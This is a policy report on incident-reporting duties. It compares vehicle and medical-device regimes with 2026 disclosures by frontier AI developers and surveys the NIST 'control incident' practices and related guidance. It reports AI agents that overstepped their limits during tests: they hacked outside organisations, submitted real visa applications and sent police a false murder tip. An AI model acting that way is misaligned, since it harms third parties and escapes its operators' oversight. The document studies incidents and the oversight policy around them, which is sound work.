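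The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software recall had stopped its robotaxis from driving past school buses while children got on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, and that the recall filing listed no collisions. The order's crash reports therefore could not have alerted NHTSA to the fault, and it had to find out in other ways.

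### How NHTSA has enforced the order

The leading case began on October 2, 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged the person about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video the next day but did not mention the dragging in either its one-day or ten-day report. The company first described it in an update on November 3.

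NHTSA was able to treat the omission as a violation, even though it already had the video, because the reporting form requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In a September 2024 settlement, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for better reporting, and add missing details to four older reports. For two years it also had to report every 90 days on its software changes, its traffic violations and the miles its cars drove in each zip code. NHTSA does not require any other company to report mileage.

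$1.5 million is a modest sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and the crash had heavier consequences. Fortune (2024) reported that California revoked Cruise's permit, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

The legal maximum is much higher than Cruise paid. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully faces up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series. If each late report counts as a separate violation, 100 reports that are each 50 days late would reach the cap:

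100 × 50 × $27,874 = $139,370,000

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after noticing that the company had reported some crashes months late (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it (Claims Journal, 2025). In October NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than 100 reports and asked when the company had first learned of each crash. It also demanded a history of every system outage that might have affected reporting and an explanation of why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

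Late reports can delay safety work. Tesla took seven months to report a fatal crash that happened on November 28, 2023. It filed the report on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or fog is blinding the car's cameras. In October 2024, four crash reports filed under the order prompted NHTSA to open an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency identified nine relevant crashes, and that by Tesla's analysis the update might have affected three of them. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and said that gaps in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report such crashes.

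### Adverse-event reports for AI medical devices

Before 2021, NHTSA relied on rules that required companies to report some deaths and injuries quarterly. Those reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and companies had to file them only when someone had alleged a defect. The FDA is still in a similar position with medical devices that use AI. It has authorised more than 1,000 of them, such as software that looks for tumours or strokes in scans, but collects reports on them through a system built for all medical devices.

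Section 519 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act authorizes the FDA to require injury reports for medical devices, and part 803 of the agency's regulations sets out the details. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone. Doctors' offices do not have to report. Everyone who must report uses Form 3500A or its electronic equivalent, and filing it is not an admission of fault.

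The Act sets civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. These penalties apply to a reporting failure only if it was a significant or knowing departure from the rules or created a risk to public health. NHTSA does not have to show any of this to penalize a reporting failure.

Researchers have found little information about AI in the resulting reports. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat, Fong and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices to see whether they could support the patient safety program that Executive Order 14110 had called for. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell.

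In *More than Algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues examined 266 events from 2015 to 2021 and traced 82 per cent to problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7 per cent of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. These figures include only problems that people noticed and reported. A blurred scan is obvious at once, but a tumour that the software missed may be found only years later, and the doctor may never connect it with the software.

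The legal definition of a malfunction, which is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, adds to the difficulty. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90 per cent of tumours, any single miss may be within specification, and a fault appears only when someone compares many cases. A gradual loss of accuracy, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner, is just as hard to capture in a form about one patient. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) assessed the FDA's database for roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Some clinical software is outside the system because in 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support tools from the definition of a device.

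### Five features of an enforceable duty

The vehicle and medical device duties each have a named statute, a defined trigger, a deadline, a standard form and a penalty. NHTSA has needed all five. Section 30166 allowed it to demand Tesla's internal records as well as its crash reports. Because the triggers are defined, NHTSA doesn't have to argue over whether a crash was serious enough to report, and the deadline establishes when a report is late. Because Cruise had to complete a standard form, leaving out the dragging was a violation, and the prospect of daily penalties gave the company a reason to settle.

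The Super Intelligence Force demanded in October 2026 that AI developers disclose incidents, but it did not state a penalty for failing to do so. Of the other four features of these older regimes, the trigger would be the hardest to copy. It is clear whether an air bag has deployed, but a model that exceeds its permissions may leave no visible damage, and its developer may be the only one able to detect what happened.

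## Incident reports from frontier AI developers

No US federal law clearly requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, to report that one of their models has escaped from a test or broken into someone else's computers (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Until October 2026 the Trump administration left disclosure to the companies. It then declared reporting "not optional" but issued no rule. In December it told agencies to look for ways to reduce the legal risk for companies that report voluntarily.

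### Disclosures before October 2026

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or filling in web forms. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own tests, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

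Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 of its test runs. It announced on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Lowenstein noted that the model identified the system as real and stopped in only one of these cases.

Other disclosures came more slowly. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

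Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings after the July disclosures. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, according to CFO Dive.

The White House was already working on a framework for overseeing the most powerful models before their release. In early August officials showed the final version to companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published in September. No federal statute specified what counts as an incident, how a company should report one, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it.

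### The visa applications

The case that changed the administration's position began with a routine test. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to police about an unsolved murder. The main dates are:

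- May 2026: the model submits one application for a non-immigrant visa.
- July: an Anthropic model sends the false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department.
- August: the model being tested on the visa form submits 19 more applications.
- Late September: Anthropic discovers the incidents.
- October 8: Anthropic tells the State Department about the applications. It notifies the Philadelphia police at around the same time.
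- October 9: Anthropic informs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, which issues its demand to all AI companies. That evening Anthropic publishes its own report.

The applications were incomplete and the State Department processed none of them. An official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. In its report, Anthropic confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

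Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. Anthropic discovered the May application at least three and a half months after it was made, then took one to two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of it before Anthropic noticed the tip. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened these delays by a week or two. To shorten them by months, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice such behaviour.

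### What the task force demanded

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the task force's statement in full. Its leaders told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed. They also said that every AI company must:

- disclose incidents involving its models immediately;
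- remedy any harm;
- work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat;
- cooperate with federal and state law enforcement;
- put concrete safeguards in place.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The directive left out most of the details that a reporting rule normally specifies, so companies had to guess at them.

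The task force did not define "incidents involving their models", which could mean anything from a hacked government server to a chatbot's bad medical advice. State legislators have tried to be more precise, but their definitions leave out most of the incidents of 2026. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, using essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met that definition.

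The European Union has had similar trouble. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the act required OpenAI to report the attack.

The task force also set no deadline other than "immediately", and did not say whether the time runs from the incident or its discovery. It named no office to receive the reports. It claimed authority from the government's responsibility for national security and from a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading labs, apparently the voluntary accord of September 2026, but cited no statute. It warned that delay "will not be tolerated" but specified no penalty. The demand therefore lacked most of what lets NHTSA enforce its crash reporting requirement.

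After a review of the Medicare breach, Australia's government announced in November that it would legislate to require frontier developers to report cyber incidents and misaligned AI behaviour, according to *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* (Sugue, 2026). It would also create a regulator with power to impose penalties.

### The task force's work since October

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has until mid-February 2027 to finish its work under its October charter. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also run a working group on the September accord. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

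It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Stan reported that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks users try to get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. In mid-November Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies.

On December 3 the task force agreed on the first deadlines under the accord with six companies. The deadlines cover auditors, safety teams, technical controls and board reviews, but not incident reports, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Two months after calling reporting mandatory, the task force had apparently not published a form or a timetable for companies.

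### The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

Federal agencies had begun working on AI incidents before the visa case. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the government to add AI to its existing incident response plans, with NIST in the lead, according to the slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. On October 16, a day after the task force adopted its charter, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST's CAISI signed them under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

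NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) arranges the ten in five stages.

| Stage | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve the evidence and study it. 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent. |
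| Recover | 7. Check that the containment holds, and improve it, before restarting any agent. |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Inform the public. |

The agencies want developers to prepare for incidents by giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, defining the task's limits, and building a way to stop the agent quickly. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weak points in a test environment. They should also score incidents by severity, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done to them.

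The agencies advise developers to restrict an agent's network access, where possible to a strict list of approved addresses, and to route its traffic through a monitored gateway. In the visa case, a list that omitted the State Department's website would have kept the Anthropic model off that site. The gateway's records might have exposed the first application in May, three months before the other 19.

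The agencies also supplied the definition that the task force had left out. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee the agent. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

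Federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is information or a computer system. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and the target need not be a computer system. The agencies' examples are an agent that contacts outsiders without permission, makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery. The visa applications and the false murder tip both fit this description well, though neither involved a break-in.

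If an attacker plants hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is not in itself a control incident under the definition. Michael's process is supposed to cover jailbreaks and hacks as well, so a company may eventually have to classify the same event under two federal schemes. The agencies left severity scores partly to future work, and until they settle them, each developer must judge for itself whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant".

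Hoefer reports that the practices include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root cause analysis and an after-action report. They also include channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. He argues that near-misses deserve attention because, unlike a single accident, they can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing.

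In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice and may not know that an AI agent was involved until the developer tells them.

In November NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its report on the May workshop. The report lists NIST's next tasks, which include updating SP 800-61, its standard guide to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

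### Would the 2022 cyber incident law have covered the visa case?

Congress has passed one broad law on reporting cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It followed major attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, at a time when the government relied largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. The law directs CISA to require companies in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and finance, to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

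The reporting duty takes effect only through a final rule, and CISA missed the statutory deadline for issuing one. In July 2026, the agency expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which listed a Department of Homeland Security shutdown among the causes of delay. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The law firm Wiley told companies in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that they could still seek meetings with officials during the review.

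The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Such reviews normally last up to 90 days, so this one would end by December 30 unless the White House extended it. Cairncross has said that officials paid close attention to fitting the rule into existing reporting requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

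Even a finished rule would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, for reasons that appear at each step of the test:

1. **Is the company covered?** Possibly. CISA's 2024 proposal covered companies above small-business size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, one of which is information technology. The scope of the final rule was still open in October.
2. **Did the company suffer the incident?** No. CIRCIA requires a report from the organisation that experiences an incident, and nobody attacked Anthropic. The State Department received the forms, but federal agencies report cyber incidents under a separate statute.
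3. **Was it a substantial cyber incident?** Probably not. The model used a public form as any visitor could, and compromised no system.
4. **Did the report arrive in time?** No, if there had been a duty. Even if Anthropic discovered the applications on the last day of September, it told the State Department eight days later, or 192 hours.

The most important point for AI policy is that Congress wrote CIRCIA to collect reports from victims. If the rule had been in force in July and covered Hugging Face, the platform might have had to report being hacked. OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking, would probably have had no duty to report it, even though it was the company that could explain how the agents had escaped. Extending CIRCIA to more companies would not fix this, because the duty would still fall on the victim.

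### From a warning to a safe harbour

In mid-November the task force changed its approach and urged agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, for the next 12 months and perhaps longer. The White House does not appear to have published the recommendation. This account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's news page that relies on an administration official. Officials reportedly told agencies that their existing standards for taking regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the task force, attended the meeting.

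A White House memo dated December 7 tells agencies to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). This arrangement is called a "safe harbour" because the government promises not to use information volunteered in good faith against the company that shared it. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. The memo also covers incidents that no law requires them to disclose.

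According to reporters, the task force wanted agencies in November to limit liability for 12 months. The December memo, as they describe it, instead gives agencies 12 months to encourage reporting and work out what protection to offer. A company that reported an incident in December 2026 therefore could not yet count on any new protection.

It is also unclear how much the memo would help an AI developer. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the memo as covering individuals and companies that find a security weakness or incident and report it to help repair or prevent damage. The Hugging Face attack easily fits that description, but the visa applications may not, because they exploited no security weakness.

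The memo treats incident reports as voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the October statement demanding them. If AI companies had a legal duty to disclose incidents, the government would not need to coax them. The administration may want companies to report both because they must and because they are encouraged to, but the memo makes it harder to argue that the October demand created a binding duty.

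A presidential memo also cannot offer much protection on its own. It can lead agencies to drop certain cases or amend their own rules, but only Congress can change a federal statute or bar private lawsuits under federal law, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from liability when they share cyber threat data through approved channels. Those protections expire on December 11, 2026, the same day as the Defense Production Act, unless Congress renews them. Banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

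### Should the law protect companies that report?

The main argument for protection is that developers control the evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have traced the visa applications to one of its models before the company found them in its own records. A company that expects a lawsuit for every incident it discloses has a reason to report less, or to avoid searching 141,000 test runs. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out, which would also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. He cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends expanding reporting to near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports.

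Infrastructure operators make a similar case for cyber threats in general. Their associations told Congress that AI had made it urgent to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, as Geller reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026).

The argument against protection is that liability gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. If a company can avoid liability by reporting, it saves money by spending less on containment, and the victims bear the losses. Some people want to increase liability instead. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, discusses a rule under which a developer would pay for harm its AI caused even if it had taken reasonable care. He warns that the rule might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

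Developers may also face less legal risk than the case for a safe harbour implies. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that when an agent acts on its own, no party is clearly responsible, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks at present. If liability rarely arises, protection from it would do little to encourage reports, though companies may still worry about civil suits, regulators and untested legal theories.

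The effect of legal protection depends on whether it covers the report or the incident. CIRCIA protects the report. Nobody can sue a company for submitting one, and courts cannot admit it as evidence, but a victim can still sue over the attack and prove the case from other records. Similarly, the FDA does not treat a medical device report as an admission of fault. The December memo could go further, since Stan writes that a company that comes forward could gain protection from legal exposure arising from the incident. That would give developers a stronger incentive to report, but an organisation whose systems an agent had damaged could lose regulators' help in getting redress.

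Protecting only the report seems the better approach for AI incidents. It removes the penalty for candour without reducing the consequences of containment failures for companies, and it lets the government reserve its sanctions for concealment. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise worked this way, because the company paid a penalty for leaving facts out of its crash reports. But this approach needs a duty to report, because otherwise a company could stay silent without breaking any rule.

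Some members of Congress would pair oversight with more liability. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer could then owe damages for an agent's false murder tip even if the developer had reported the incident the day it was discovered.

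## How NIST guidance is written and made binding

The October incident practices are advice, like almost everything NIST publishes on AI. Some of NIST's computer security documents also started as advice, but federal agencies, defence contractors and doctors who prescribe opioids electronically now have to follow them. Other bodies, such as the Pentagon and the Drug Enforcement Administration, made NIST's text legally binding.

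### From an instruction to a document

NIST often starts work on a guideline because Congress or the president has asked for one. It requests information from the public, publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final text, which it may later revise. Guidance is exempt from notice-and-comment rulemaking, but NIST still has a practical reason to consult companies. They can ignore voluntary guidance, and are less likely to do so if they helped write it.

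The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) has been through most of these steps. It advises developers on how to stop people from using general-purpose models to make weapons or attack computer networks. The dates of its comment periods come from Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

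| Step | What happened with AI 800-1 |
|---|---|
| Mandate | On October 30, 2023, Executive Order 14110 gives NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models |
| Request for information | On December 21, 2023, NIST asks for public input on its tasks under the order; the deadline is February 2, 2024 |
| First public draft | NIST releases it in July 2024 and takes comments until September 9 |
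| Second public draft | NIST releases it on January 15, 2025 and takes comments until March 15 |
| Final text | None; NIST still called the document a draft in October 2026 |

The first draft gave developers seven objectives. Before training, developers should estimate how people might misuse the planned model. They should then protect the model from theft, test it, and delay its release until the risk is under control. After release, they should watch for misuse and respond to it.

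More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but asked NIST to add a mechanism for reporting misuse after a model's release and to address systems of many AI agents, where one misuse can cascade through a network. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft was longer, with new appendices on how to evaluate models and on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

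President Trump revoked Order 14110 five days after that draft appeared. NIST let the comment period finish, but by then it no longer had a mandate or deadline to complete the guidance. It has not finalised the draft in the 20 months since, and does not appear to have withdrawn it. NIST lists the draft as a source for new security guidance on AI systems, so its advice could still reach agencies and companies that way.

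In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, now NIST's best-known AI document, and specified that it be voluntary. A president can tell NIST to rewrite the framework but cannot repeal the statute that requires it.

### What the AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, after a request for information and several drafts and workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI. The framework groups its 72 recommendations under four functions.

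| Function | What the organisation does | One recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks | Understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI |
| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it might affect | Document the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, in regular assessments |
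| Manage | Decides which risks to act on, and acts | Keep a way to override or shut down a system that departs from its intended use |

A hospital that buys software for finding tumours could apply all four practices. Its lawyers would list the privacy and medical device rules that apply. Its staff would record that the vendor had trained the software only on scans of adults, so that nobody uses it on children. Radiologists who had no part in the purchase would compare the software's findings with their own every few months, and one named manager would have the authority to switch it off.

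NIST leaves the hospital to decide how many scans the radiologists should compare and how many missed tumours are too many. A companion playbook suggests actions for each item, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of these as suit them.

### Profiles, overlays and agent standards

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and industries through documents it calls profiles. It published the final version of the first, on generative AI, on July 26, 2024. That profile covers 12 risks, including confabulation (a model's confident false statements), leaks of private data and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions in response. A second profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, was still a concept note in April 2026.

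NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as limits on who can open a file. A control overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. For an AI system, the limit on opening files might become a limit on copying a model's weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers.

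After releasing a concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to publish the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI and took feedback until February 13. On October 20, 2026, three weeks after the fiscal year ended, the project page still offered only that outline. The update that day changed the project's name, because Trump had signed an order on September 29 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

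NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already use to plan their defences. The profile covers how to secure AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attacks that use AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on January 30, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. NIST does not appear to have released a fuller draft since.

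Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 NIST asked for information on how to secure them, with responses due by March 9, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The following month it launched the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026), which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity. Comments on an identity concept paper closed on April 2. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST blog series on the subject, followed in October. Reliable identification would help in cases like the visa applications, because a website could recognise an agent and trace it to its operator. NIST has not yet issued a standard that would require such identification.

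| Work | Latest public step | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile | Published July 2024 | Final |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | Before first draft |
| Control overlays | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 | Before first draft |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Comments closed January 2026 | Preliminary draft |
| Agent identity | Comments closed April 2026; blog post in October | Concept paper |

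### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never been able to impose standards, but Lutnick said that innovators would no longer be limited by its standards.

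The center kept much of the institute's technical work. It still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates models for national security risks. The center took a new name in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes it under that name, tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute had added these same subjects to AI 800-1 in its last days under Biden.

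Other parts of the mandate are about competition. The center must assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and it has evaluated Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It must also help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus: two on spreading American AI at home and abroad, one on tracking competition with China, and two on security.

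Most of the center's newer guidance advises evaluators on how to measure a model, whereas AI 800-1 advised developers on when to hold one back. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on automated tests of language models, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. Two further publications cover the statistics of evaluations and the monitoring of AI after deployment. On November 24 the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do without it, and will take comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A sound measurement of uplift would help a developer judge whether its model makes a biological attack easier, though the developer would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

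The October incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are an exception, since they advise developers on their own conduct.

The administration also wants NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to a notice above the framework's online text, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In one affected passage, under the "govern" function, NIST advised organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion among the staff who manage AI risks. NIST's website still describes the revision as in progress.

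The deletions would leave most of the framework's advice on testing, security and human oversight intact. The generative AI profile could be harder to edit, since the 12 risks it covers include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which includes misinformation. The notice mentions only the framework, so it is unclear whether NIST must rewrite the profile too.

### How voluntary text becomes binding

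**Federal security standards.** Federal information security law lets the Secretary of Commerce make NIST standards mandatory for all agency systems except national security systems. One such standard, FIPS 200, made the guidance in SP 800-53 compulsory in 2006 by requiring agencies to choose security controls from its catalogue. An agency's chatbot runs on a federal information system, so the catalogue already applies to it. The AI overlays would explain how to apply the controls, but agencies would not have to use them unless OMB or a new standard required it.

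An agency with rulemaking power can give text from a NIST document the force of law by citing it in a rule, which is called **incorporation by reference**. The Drug Enforcement Administration did this in 2010, when it allowed doctors to prescribe controlled substances electronically. Before individual doctors can sign these prescriptions, an approved provider must verify their identity to a level defined in NIST's SP 800-63-1.

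When an agency incorporates a NIST document into a rule, the text is normally fixed, because federal rules allow an agency to incorporate only a specific edition. In October 2024 the Pentagon issued a rule on contractors' cybersecurity that incorporated the second revision of NIST's SP 800-171, five months after NIST had published the third. If an agency incorporated the current AI framework, companies would have to follow that edition until the agency amended its rule, even after NIST revised the framework. No federal agency appears to have made the AI framework binding on developers in this way.

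**Contract terms.** The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to follow SP 800-171. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company corrected its report only after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government.

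NIST's AI guidance could become binding in the same way. NIST reports an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early in the work on AI agent standards, before the results influence purchasing requirements and their supervisors' decisions.

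Some state laws reward companies for following NIST guidance. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Adopting the profile is voluntary, but it may save a company from a fine of up to $200,000 for a single violation. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a similar defence in data breach lawsuits to companies that follow NIST's cybersecurity documents.

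Texas legislators referred to the "most recent version" of the profile, so the defence changes whenever NIST revises it. If the federal government removed a risk from the profile, a company would have to do less to qualify for protection in Texas, without a vote by the state's legislature.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer may decide that a NIST document is unsuitable, but it must publicly explain its approach.

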